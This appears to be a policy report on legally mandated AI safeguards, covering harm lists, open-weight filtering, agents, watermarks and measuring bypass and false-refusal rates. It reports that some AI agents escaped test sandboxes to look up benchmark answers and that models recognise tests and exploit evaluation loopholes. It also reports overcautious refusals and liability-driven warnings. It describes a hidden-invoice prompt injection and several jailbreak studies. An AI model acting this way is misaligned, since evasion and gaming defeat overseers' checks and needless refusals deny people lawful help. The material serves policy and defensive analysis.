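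Business buyers dislike refusals too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency remained a customer, and Anthropic worked with it and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. Businesses with a legitimate need can often get this kind of adjustment, so they can accept strict default settings more easily.

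The two groups differ mainly in whether they bear the loss when a product causes harm. A bank whose assistant gives dangerous advice may face lawsuits, regulators and angry customers, so it has a financial reason to pay for a filter. An advertising agency has a similar reason to want an image generator that will not make fake nudes of celebrities. A teenager with a free image app has little to lose if it can make fake nudes of a classmate, and may have chosen it for that purpose. Even business buyers mostly ask about harms that could also hurt their business. Their contracts will protect strangers only as far as the law makes the buyer liable for harm to those strangers.

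### App stores, payment firms and hosts

Customers of an undressing app will not demand safeguards against undressing people, so any commercial pressure has to come from the companies the app depends on to reach users, take payments and stay online.

App stores have tended to act when someone gave them a list of offending apps. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could undress people in photographs, although both companies' rules prohibit such apps. Apple said it had removed 28, and Google suspended several. The apps had earned an estimated $117 million in total, though not all of it came from fake nudes, because many of the apps had other functions. The stores usually take a share of such income. The same month, three US senators asked both companies to remove X and Grok because of the sexualised images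 Grok was producing. Neither company did, and an app with hundreds of millions of users is much harder to remove than an obscure one.

Payment firms can force changes in weeks that might take a regulator years. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people, citing pressure from payment companies as well as new laws. Its card processor stopped serving it that month anyway, because the site still allowed explicit AI images. Payment firms can also cut off lawful material, and the site cannot easily appeal to a regulator or court.

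Hosting companies have mostly waited for complaints. In July 2025 the publication Indicator examined 85 undressing websites and found that 62 used hosting or related services from Amazon or Cloudflare. Amazon replied that its terms require customers to obey the law and that it acts on reports of violations. Under that policy, journalists and victims have to find the offenders, and a site that loses one host can move to another.

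## What a mandatory set of safeguards would have to cover

Statutes, lawsuits, insurers and customers each compel some safeguards but not others. A legislature that wanted one complete set would have to decide which harms the safeguards address, whom they protect, where in the system they operate, which company must supply them, and at which stage they apply, from training to repairs after release. It would have to get all five right. For example, an excellent self-harm filter in a provider's own app does not protect a teenager who uses the same model through another company's app.

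### Which harms

Two published lists make useful checklists. In its Generative AI Profile of 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named twelve risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- falsehoods that a model states confidently
- violent, hateful or otherwise dangerous content
- leaks of personal data
- environmental damage
- bias, and outputs that become too alike
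- people trusting an AI system too much or growing attached to it
- false or misleading information on a large scale
- cyberattacks, including attacks on AI systems
- infringement of copyright and other intellectual property
- obscene and abusive content, including sexual images of children
- flaws in components that come from other companies

The industry consortium MLCommons also uses twelve categories in its safety benchmark, AILuminate: violent crime, non-violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, hate, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, defamation and sexual content.

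AILuminate's list is easier to turn into a rule than NIST's, because a tester can send a prompt and judge the reply. But a single reply can't show that a user is becoming dependent on a chatbot, and no filter reduces the electricity a data centre uses. A law based only on what testers can find in a single reply would leave out several of the risks NIST lists.

European and American safeguard laws focus on catastrophes, sexual imagery and harm to children, and do much less about fraud, hate and defamation. California forbids chatbots from posing as licensed doctors, but that law does not require their medical advice to be correct. Companies' voluntary frameworks have similar gaps, and Bengio and colleagues note that they put little emphasis on unlawful surveillance. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, is broader than most and includes child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination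 and insecure computer code.

The more harms a law lists, and the more vaguely it describes them, the easier it is for a government to use safeguards for censorship. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services, for example, cover discrimination and false information but also require content to uphold "socialist core values". This risk is a good reason to add harms one at a time, even though doing so leaves gaps for longer.

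### Which people

The chatbot laws mostly protect users, while the European ban on fake nudes protects people who may never have used the system. Victims of fraud are usually bystanders too, since it was the criminal who asked for the deceptive email. A law that gives rights only to users would not protect these bystanders.

Safeguards would also have to cover languages other than English. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers have found chatbots more likely to act harmfully in languages that are rare in their training data, and people have used Swahili translations of forbidden requests as jailbreaks. If a regulator accepts tests in English alone, a Swahili-speaking teenager may get weaker protection than an English-speaking one from the same product.

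Lawmakers also have to decide which attackers a safeguard should withstand. *Beyond Training* rates twenty controls that work while a model is running, and finds thirteen adequate against users with few resources, six against users with moderate resources and only three against users with the resources of a state. A mandate can therefore prevent much casual misuse, but the same controls are unlikely to stop an intelligence service.

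### Which layer

Most of these controls already exist commercially. *Beyond Training* calls a control "currently deployable" if a major provider has the underlying technology in production, and fifteen of the twenty qualify. They operate at different points:

- **At the account:** identifying the customer, licensing access, limiting the number of requests and restricting where the model runs
- **At the prompt and answer:** filtering forbidden content and inspecting the model's written reasoning
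- **At the tool:** setting rules for an agent's actions, isolating the programs it runs and signing records of what it does
- **After a problem:** suspending a customer or withdrawing a version of the model

The technology for proving that a provider uses its controls is much less advanced. On the paper's scale, secure hardware that could attest which model produced an answer is roughly two or three years from use in ordinary AI services, and cryptographic proofs of the whole computation are five to ten years away. Today a regulator could order a provider to filter every answer, but it could not confirm from outside that a particular answer had been filtered, so it would need inspections and access to logs.

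Which company has to do the work for a given safeguard can depend on the provider. Amazon sells its cloud customers a filter that they configure themselves. Anthropic enforces its rules on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but the deployer has to send text to it. Google lets deployers set the strictness of four content filters and keeps its filter for child sexual abuse material permanently on. If a law required only that outputs be filtered, two deployers with identical products could face quite different amounts of work because they use different providers.

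Adding layers of safeguards helps only if they fail in different ways. Suppose a dangerous request has to pass three filters, each of which misses one request in ten. If the filters fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one request in 1,000, gets through. But suppose the filters were all trained on the same examples, and 2% of dangerous requests use a trick that those examples lacked. By a formula in Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, as much as 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1%, of dangerous requests could then get through. Adding more filters of the same kind could not guarantee that this share falls below 2%. A law that simply required three layers would encourage companies to add cheap copies of the filters they already have.

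### Which company and which stage

Every safeguard needs a company that can operate it and a time when it must work. Eslamimehr proposes a signed record for each release, listing test results, unresolved problems, access limits, plans for monitoring and rollback, and the date the approval expires. The expiry date is the most useful part for a legislature, because a filter that worked in January may be easy to bypass by June. After release, the provider could restrict the service, disable tools or return to an approved version.

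Existing laws cover these five parts very unevenly:

| Law | Harms | People protected | Layer | Company bound | Stage | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Fake nudes, child sexual abuse material | People depicted | Provider's choice | Mainly the provider | Release and correction | Other harms |
| California SB 243 and SB 1119 | Self-harm, sexual content, emotional dependence | Mostly children | Conversation and account settings | Chatbot operator | Before release to audit | Most harm to adults |
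| New York S9051B | Manipulative, sexual and self-harm features | Minors | Conversation and age check | Chatbot operator | Operation | Adults |
| EU duties for the largest models | Catastrophes, harmful manipulation | The public | Provider's choice | Model provider | Development to incident reports | Everyday harms |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophes | The public | Developer's choice | Mainly large frontier developers | Internal use, release and incident reports | Everyday harms |
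| EU, Californian and Chinese marking laws | Deception | Viewers and listeners | Output | Providers, some deployers and platforms | Creation and sharing | Harm that a label cannot prevent |

None of these laws requires a safeguard designed to protect adults from AI-written investment scams. They barely cover companies that host AI systems, although a cloud company may be the only one that can cut off a dangerous deployment. Europe's postponed duties for high-risk systems will eventually close part of the gap in protections against bias.

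### Open-weight models

Users of an open-weight model can bypass its outer filters and train away its refusals, so the safeguard most likely to survive is the model's lack of harmful knowledge.

The Beijing company Moonshot tried to create such a gap in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it introduced in October 2026. According to NIST, the safeguards in the previous version, K3, had not stopped it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations in British and American government tests. For the new model, Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data and practice exercises while keeping general coding skills (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

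The removal had a real but modest effect. On Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, a version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model solved 81%, so the failure rate doubled (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). But the released model was still more than twice as successful as K3, the model it replaced, which had solved only 33.3%. Hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming, so Moonshot probably could not have removed much more hacking skill without making the model worse at its main job.

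Research on other subjects is more encouraging. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data, then tried to teach the models what they had missed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). They withstood nearly every type of attack better than models with other defences. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, although it weakened defences that the researchers had added after the initial training.

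Filtering can also be quite precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Removing individual tokens from the training data reduced the models' medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, but preserved more of their other knowledge. The method worked better on larger models, and the largest needed about 7,000 times as much computing power to learn the filtered subject. The models could still learn to respond appropriately to medical questions, so developers can combine filtering with refusal training.

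These results suggest that filtering works better for facts a model can do without, such as details of particular pathogens, than for skills that overlap with useful ones. An image generator trained without nudity should also be worse at making fake nudes, though its developer would lose some artistic and medical uses. But *Deep Ignorance* found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and this limit matters more as models gain search tools.

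A mandate for open-weight models would therefore have to focus mainly on the period before release. Bengio and colleagues recommend testing what a bad actor could achieve by retraining the model, and describe staged releases, in which progressively larger groups get access. Sites that host models can remove versions altered for harmful purposes. This stops many casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can keep and share it.

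The harder decision is how capable an open model may be. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend the "absolute frontier of cyber capability". That resembles a test of marginal risk, which measures how much danger a release adds to what people can already obtain. Moonshot reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7%, so Kimi's 81% added little on this measure. But if every developer compares its model only with the last one, many small steps can add up to a large increase in danger. A fixed limit would prevent that, but it would also deny everyone else the same abilities.

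Open models have considerable benefits. They let researchers look for flaws, hospitals keep patient data on their own computers, and developers adapt AI to languages that large companies neglect. Moonshot argues that they also help organisations secure old software that few people inspect. I don't think these benefits justify skipping testing, but they are a strong reason not to ban open weights in general.

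### Models that another company wraps or retrains

Suppose a small company sells schools a homework helper built on another company's model. It might only wrap the model, adding instructions, a screen design and perhaps a filter. Or it might fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good tutoring, which changes the weights. The helper then answers a pupil's question about methods of suicide.

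With a wrapped model, the two companies can divide the repair fairly easily. The homework company can block such questions within hours, contact the school and check its logs for similar conversations. It also knows that its users are children, which the provider may not know. Only the provider can retrain the model, and it should find out whether other deployers' products give the same answer.

Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell who was at fault for the answer. *Deep Ignorance* notes that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards, so the tutoring examples may have damaged the model's refusals even if none of them mentioned suicide. The homework company should repeat the safety tests after fine-tuning, but it can do so only if the provider supplies the tests or explains which protections fine-tuning might weaken.

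Where the fine-tuning happens also matters. If the homework company uses the provider's own fine-tuning service, the provider can keep its external filters running and test the altered model. If the company downloads the weights, the provider can do neither. *Beyond Training* rates output filters as inadequate against a moderately capable person who retrains a model to evade them, but notes that controls outside the model can survive retraining. A sensible law would leave the provider responsible for the controls it still operates and make whoever changes the weights responsible for testing the result.

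European rules draw the line slightly differently. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its new provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold may be a reasonable way to identify who built a model, but it works poorly for identifying who made it dangerous, because removing refusals takes far less compute. The homework company could ruin the safeguards and stay well below the threshold. Other rules might still apply to it, including the ban on intimate imagery if it sold an image tool.

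Fixes also have to reach deployers. If the provider fixes the original model, the homework company's fine-tuned copy does not automatically improve, and the company may have to train it again. A law could require providers to notify deployers of serious flaws, and require deployers to install the fix or stop offering the affected feature. The provider of an open-weight model may not know whom to notify. Bengio and colleagues say it remains unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies such a model for harmful purposes.

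Under California's SB 942, a law on marking AI-made content, a provider that licenses its system must require the licensee by contract to preserve the marking function. If the provider learns that the licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Legislators could use the same approach for other safeguards, although revoking a licence does not stop someone who already has the weights and ignores the law.

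### Agents and harmful actions

A text filter can miss an agent's most harmful behaviour. Suppose a wholesaler gives an agent access to its email and bank account. A fraudster tells the agent, in hidden text on an invoice, that a supplier has changed banks. The agent transfers €40,000 to the fraudster and writes "Invoice paid", which a text filter would let through.

Restricting access would not have helped much, because the agent needed both the email and the bank account to do its job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes such access control from "action control", which limits what an agent may do at the moment it acts. The wholesaler's payment software could refuse transfers to new accounts, or require a person's approval for any payment above €1,000. Because the software applies these rules outside the model,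 they work even if the hidden text has fooled the agent.

All four large suppliers that *Beyond Training* examined offer ways to restrict an agent's actions. They differ more on sandboxes, isolated environments where an agent can run programs without affecting other systems. OpenAI supplies a ready-made one, while Anthropic, Google and Amazon mostly give customers guidance for building their own. A duty that fell only on deployers would leave much of the hardest work to the wholesaler, which probably has no security engineers. The law could instead require suppliers to ship agents with strict limits that customers must deliberately loosen.

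None of these controls gives complete protection. An agent that pays bills cannot do its job entirely inside a sandbox, and some agents have escaped theirs. Constantin reported that Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox in August 2026 to look for a benchmark's answers online, much as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Human approval can also fail because people tend to trust automated systems too much. An employee who approves 200 correct payments a day may not read the next one carefully.

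Companies therefore need to be able to trace and reverse what an agent did. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a record that links the original data to the agent's decision, the action and its effects. In the wholesaler's case, such a record would show that the hidden text led to the payment, and would help determine whether the email software, the model or the payment rule needs fixing. It would not recover the money, so for actions that nobody can undo, a delay or a second approval is more useful than a good log.

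The laws in the table mostly don't cover this kind of harm. A €40,000 theft is far below the thresholds for catastrophic damage, and it involves neither a child nor an intimate image. The wholesaler would have to rely on its contracts, its insurance or the courts.

### Marks on AI-made content

Several governments now require providers to mark what their systems produce. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply in August 2026, requires them to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a way that software can read, with some exceptions and extra time for older systems. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes. California's SB 942 took effect the same month for systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers of these systems must put hidden marks in images, audio and video, give users the option of a visible label, and offer a free detection tool, but the law does not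 cover text.

China's rules, in force since September 2025, extend beyond providers to the platforms where content is posted. Providers must add visible labels to many kinds of content and put identifying information in the file. Platforms must check uploads for that information and warn viewers about content that appears to be AI-made. A user can ask for a version without the visible label, but the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

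A hidden mark, or watermark, can be a faint pattern in an image's pixels or in a sound wave, or a slight preference for certain words in a text. Providers can also record a file's origin in its metadata, the information attached to the file. Both methods help platforms and investigators trace content and help honest users avoid misleading anyone. But people can remove or forge the marks and metadata, according to Bengio and colleagues. Someone who runs an open-weight model may also be able to switch the marking off. From January 2027, California will forbid websites to knowingly offer downloads of models that lack the required marks. This should make unmarked models harder to find, but it will not remove existing copies.

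Even a perfect mark prevents only deception. A fake nude with a clear label can still humiliate the woman it depicts, and correct instructions for making a weapon are just as dangerous when the reader knows that AI wrote them. A missing mark doesn't prove that a video is real. Marks can also be forged, so a politician caught taking a bribe on camera could have someone add an AI watermark to the genuine recording and then call it fake.

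## Measuring whether a safeguard works

Under the EU's ban on fake nudes, a provider needs evidence that its safeguards prevent forbidden pictures or make them sufficiently unlikely. That means measuring how often the safeguards let forbidden answers through (the bypass rate) and how often they block permitted requests (false refusals).

A chatbot can achieve a bypass rate of zero by refusing everything, or a false refusal rate of zero by having no safeguards. If a law limits only bypasses, the easiest way to comply may be to block whole subjects, such as all questions about medicines. Companies can meet a limit on false refusals alone by weakening their filters.

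Limits on both errors, such as China's pass marks, make this kind of gaming harder. But a company that picks its own test questions could still choose openly harmful requests that any filter would catch and cooking questions that none would block. The useful questions are hard to classify as harmful or harmless, such as a nurse asking about a lethal dose and a disguised request for the same information.

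### What the numbers can show

Suppose a provider sends 1,000 forbidden requests to its chatbot and the filter blocks them all. The provider can then say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of such requests would get past the filter, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests is (1 − 0.003)^1,000, or about 5%. On a service that receives 100,000 forbidden requests a month, 300 could still get through. To lower that limit to 0.01%, the provider would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

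Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 78% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.97^50). Real attempts are rarely independent. Someone who learns from each refusal will do better than this calculation predicts, and someone who repeats a request that the filter always blocks will never succeed.

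This calculation favours safeguards that limit the number of attempts. If the provider suspends an account after five blocked requests, the attacker's chance falls from 78% to about 14%, with no improvement to the filter at all. (He may be able to open another account, of course.)

The third calculation concerns rare harms. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. The table shows what it does to a million requests on each of two services, an ordinary assistant, where one request in 10,000 is harmful, and an image tool, where one in 20 is.

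| Result per million requests | Ordinary assistant | Image tool |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 99 | 49,500 |
| Harmful requests let through | 1 | 500 |
| Permitted requests blocked | About 5,000 | 4,750 |
| Share of blocked requests that were harmful | 2% | 91% |

On the assistant, the filter blocks about 50 permitted requests for every harmful one, even though both of its error rates look good. A second check greatly improves this ratio, which is one advantage of OpenAI's two-tier system. If a slower model cleared 95% of the wrongly flagged requests and 5% of the harmful ones, the assistant would block 250 permitted requests and 94 harmful ones.

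### How long it takes to break a chatbot's safeguards

Some of the best outside evidence on chatbots comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI says its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined. These are techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful requests.

AISI also measures how much time its expert testers need to find a jailbreak. For biological misuse, this time rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) said the time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models.

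This is real progress, but on a narrow subject. Davies reported that one model withstood attempts to get help with biological misuse for about five hours, but attempts to get other harmful material for only about 10 minutes. He attributed the improvement to companies' effort and investment. Models' general capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in how well they resisted jailbreaks, so lawmakers should not expect safeguards to improve just because models do. The UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says protection still varies between companies.

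The expert time needed to break a safeguard helps a regulator judge who it might stop. Seven hours of skilled work will put off a curious teenager but not an organised group. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, the next person may need only a minute to copy it. The measure also doesn't count false refusals, so a company could increase the time by blocking legitimate biologists.

Anthropic has published figures for bypasses, false refusals and computing power together. In early 2025 it reported that a set of classifiers, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the system needed 23.7% more computing power. In January 2026 the company described a newer version that refused 0.05% of real traffic and used a fortieth of the extra computing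 power of a simpler design.

Per million requests, those rates mean about 3,800 extra refusals for the first system and 500 refusals for the second. The company was testing its own product, and machine-written attacks may be easier to stop than those of a determined person. But the drop in refusals makes it harder for a rival to justify having no such classifier.

### Why published rates for image generators disagree

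*RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company White Circle, gives the most careful recent figures for image generators. An automated program wrote prompts meant to get past the safeguards, and each prompt was tried three times. For nudity, a prompt counted as a success only if a person confirmed that at least one of the three images was an explicit violation.

| Generator | Nudity | Graphic violence | Self-harm | Suicide | Hate |
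|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 19.1% | 11.2% | 7.4% | 31.0% |
| Nano Banana 2 (Google) | 9.5% | 20.9% | 47.0% | 9.0% | 21.3% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 13.3% | 5.4% | 0.9% | 10.1% | 32.9% |

Most of the figures outside the nudity column are estimates, which the researchers got by correcting an automated judge's count for its known errors. They also attacked DALL·E 3 somewhat differently in those categories, so small differences mean little. But the large differences show that a good result on one harm is little evidence of a good result on another, since DALL·E 3 did worst of the three on nudity and best on self-harm.

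None of these rates measures how often ordinary users' requests produce forbidden images. The program first made 2,500 image requests per run to search for strategies that worked, and the nudity column shows the results for the best of them. During the search, the rates for nudity were only 1.5% to 5.7%. The study is also an imperfect guide to compliance with the EU's ban, because it tested for nudity in general, not for nude pictures of identifiable people.

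Counting the failures was difficult. NudeNet, an automatic detector that earlier researchers had relied on, found only 5% to 24% of the violations that people confirmed, depending on the generator. Another detector, InternVL2, found at least 79% of them, but most of the images it flagged were not violations. When Kharlapenko and colleagues repeated one earlier attack, NudeNet counted 17 of 33 prompts as successes, but a judge calibrated against human decisions found only three violating images in 990 tries.

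Human judgment is also an imperfect measure. The annotators all came from the research team, and their agreement on nudity scored 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. They agreed even less about hate and violence. If a law set a maximum bypass rate for hateful images without specifying who judges them, a company's choice of judge could determine whether it complied.

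The choice of attack matters just as much. Three older methods had a 0% success rate against DALL·E 3 under the stricter scoring, whereas White Circle's program succeeded with 13.3% of its prompts. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reported a rate above 50% for the same model, and another team had earlier reported 86%. These studies used different prompts and definitions of success, so their results do not really contradict one another. DALL·E 3's provider could therefore truthfully quote the 0% figure while a campaigner quotes the 86%.

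Regulators do not always need this much precision. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Seven would undress a woman when plainly asked. An authority with few experts could start with tests like this and leave disputes over fractions of a per cent for later.

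### What the tests miss

A test result applies to one version of a product, and providers change their models and filters often. A repair may stop only the reported attack. In June 2026 the testing company Mindgard got ChatGPT to make sexualised and violent images. OpenAI said it had fixed an earlier weakness that allowed nude deepfakes of real people, but the researchers used another approach to make a new image and showed it to the BBC, according to Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. A regulator that checks a repair should therefore test variations on the reported attack as well as the attack itself.

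Results in English may not hold in other languages, as the jailbreaks in Swahili showed. Testing each language separately takes many tests. Running 1,000 tests for each of AILuminate's twelve kinds of harm in each of 20 languages would take 240,000 tests. Even if the safeguard passed them all, its bypass rate could still be as high as 0.3% for each combination of harm and language.

Long conversations are even harder to test. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on. A tester who scores the reply to a single message about suicide may learn very little about how the chatbot would respond to a teenager who has confided in it every night for months. Testers can simulate such a user with another model, but then someone has to check that the simulated teenager behaves like a real one.

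Some models also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. The same doubt applies to refusal training, since a model may decline a request partly because it recognises a test.

Real traffic is hard to use for measuring a safeguard because a provider's logs mostly record what its filters caught. To find what the filters missed, someone has to read conversations they let through. On the ordinary assistant in the table above, only one request in a million is both harmful and missed, so reviewers would have to read millions of harmless messages to find a handful of failures, and few users would welcome having their messages read. Reports from victims and outside researchers take less work to gather, but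 they can't give a failure rate because nobody knows how many failures went unreported.

### What too much caution costs

The harms of false refusal are mostly small and scattered. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a user in the lingerie trade complained that the image model had suddenly begun to reject ordinary product pictures. The user had been saving money on photo shoots and no longer could. One complaint proves little, but it describes the kind of lawful use that the European ban deliberately does not prohibit and that a cautious provider might block anyway.

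There is much better evidence about caution in health advice. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long randomised trial at a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments and compared them with patients of the same doctors who were not offered one.

The chatbot attached a warning to about 88% of its mentions of antibiotics and 91% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to guardrails that developers add to limit their legal liability. A developer can be sued over bad advice about a drug, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test.

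Treatment followed the same pattern. The share of patients who received a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share of visits that included a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Only 17% of patients offered the chatbot used it, so the estimated effects on actual users were about five times larger. Total spending did not change. Patients with access reported lower satisfaction and were less inclined to follow their doctor's advice.

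It is unclear whether the fewer prescriptions harmed patients. Doctors in China often overprescribe antibiotics, so some patients may have benefited, and the researchers found no evidence of worse health in the short term. The trial also compared having a chatbot with having none, so it cannot separate the effect of the guardrails from the effect of getting any advice. Comparing a chatbot that gives the usual warnings with one that gives fewer would come closer to isolating the guardrails' effect.

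Still, the trial shows that a safeguard can apparently change what happens to thousands of people while scoring perfectly on both error rates. A tester would record no false refusals, because the chatbot answered these patients, and no bypasses, because it gave no forbidden advice. If courts punish bad advice about drugs but never needless tests, developers have good reason to keep that tilt.

### Why a perfect filter may be impossible

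In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs and a perfect guard as a computer program that blocks all of those outputs and passes all others. They prove that, if the model can produce any text of finite length, a perfect guard exists if and only if an algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the policy.

The proof needs only a few steps:

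1. If such an algorithm exists, a provider can use it as the guard, and it will never make a mistake.
2. Now suppose instead that someone already has a perfect guard. To find out whether a text breaks the policy, search for a prompt that makes the model produce that text. The search always ends, because the model can produce any text.
3. Give the prompt and the text to the guard. Its verdict is always correct, so the search and the guard together are an algorithm that decides the policy.
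4. If no algorithm can decide the policy, there can therefore be no perfect guard.

A computer can check for banned phrases by searching for them, but it can't always determine what a program will do. Suppose a policy forbids the model to write any program that would ever delete a customer's files. Take any harmless calculation and add a last line that deletes the files. The resulting program breaks the policy only if the calculation finishes, so a perfect guard could tell whether any calculation will finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do that in every case.

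For a policy of this kind, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If it made only a finite number, a programmer could list the corrections and build a perfect guard, which is impossible for such a policy. For the same reason, a guard that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

Although the theorem implies that a guard will make infinitely many mistakes, it sets no minimum for the average error rate, and in principle all the mistakes could be on texts that nobody will ever write. Commercial models also have a maximum output length, so their possible outputs are finite in number. A perfect guard for them exists in principle, though it might have to be an impossibly long list. The same is true of pictures with a fixed number of pixels. A company therefore can't use the theorem to excuse a filter that fails once in 50 attempts.

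But a low average error rate doesn't show that a safeguard works, because attackers look for the errors. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss per use: the chance that the user is an attacker, times the chance that the attacker succeeds, times the loss from a success. If one use in 10,000 is an attack, half the attacks succeed and each success costs $1,000, the expected loss is at least 5 cents per use, or $500,000 over 10 million uses, however rarely the filter fails for everyone else.

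Exact enforcement is sometimes possible at another point in the system. A program that monitors an agent's actions can stop every forbidden one if someone has listed those actions and the program detects each one in time. The wholesaler's payment rule works this way, but such a rule does not help when the harm is in the generated text or image itself.

The European ban also poses a problem that the theorem does not address. The same intimate picture can be lawful if the woman in it explicitly consented and forbidden if she did not. No filter can determine consent from the pixels, so the provider has to get that information elsewhere or block the picture in both cases.

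For rules about an output's meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues advise policymakers to set a tolerated error rate and state what kind of use and attacker they have in mind. They also want someone to review the filter's mistakes, including what it wrongly withheld, since that could be a warning or remedy somebody needed. If a law instead demands that a chatbot never flatter a child, as New York's may, nearly every provider will probably break it at some point, and the attorney general will have to choose which providers to pursue.

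## Ways of writing "sufficient" into law

A legislature that accepts some failures still has to say how many are too many, or decide who will. Existing laws use five main forms:

- a list of features that a product must have, or of things it must not do
- a numerical pass mark on a test
- a general standard, such as "reasonable" or "state of the art"
- a plan that the developer writes for itself and must follow
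- an outside audit, often against a technical standard that experts have written

Lawmakers can combine them. Illinois's SB 315, for example, makes developers write a plan and hire an auditor to check that they follow it.

### Rules, standards and plans

Legal theorists call a command a rule if lawmakers settle its content in advance, and a standard if a court or regulator supplies the content afterwards. A speed limit of 50 km/h is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to work out the answer before the law takes effect. Standards usually cost more to use, because each company has to predict the answer and a court may then have to work it out again. Companies are also more likely to act as lawmakers intended if they can cheaply find out what the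 law requires.

Suppose a regulator can write a detailed test for image filters for €2 million, or a vague clause for €200,000. Each company would spend €5,000 applying the test, or €30,000 on lawyers and experts to interpret the clause. The test saves each company €25,000, so it pays for itself once 72 companies have used it. If new jailbreaks force the regulator to rewrite the test every year at the same price, 72 companies must use it each year for it to pay for itself. These figures are invented, but they suggest why a precise rule makes more sense for chatbots, which hundreds of companies sell, than for the few most capable models.

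Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed the law is. Recital 12 of the European ban on fake nudes is long and detailed, but "adequate" is still a standard, because a provider may learn only afterwards whether its filter was good enough.

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify laws by the stage at which they intervene. A law can prescribe the equipment or steps a company uses, the results it must achieve, or the planning it must do. The third approach, called management-based regulation, leaves decisions to the people who know most about the risks. It works best where companies differ greatly and regulators have trouble measuring results. Those conditions fit the catastrophic risks of frontier models fairly well, but they fit an app that digitally undresses people poorly, because an official can test one in an afternoon.

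Their best-known example is food safety. American meat inspectors traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal most bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring each meat and poultry plant to identify its own hazards, choose the points in production where it could control them, set a limit at each point and correct any breach. A plant does not need approval for its plan, but inspectors can read its records and take their own samples. A plant that ships contaminated food can be in violation even if it has a plan. California's SB 53 also requires a plan, but a developer that faithfully follows a weak one does not break that law when its model causes harm.

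### China's pass marks

China is the main example of a country that uses numbers. Its Interim Measures of 2023 apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file or register them through local branches of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before public launch.

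The numbers came in February 2024 with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003 after TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. A provider assesses its own service or hires someone to do it, and submits the report when it files. If it does the assessment itself, at least three senior people must sign the report, including its legal representative.

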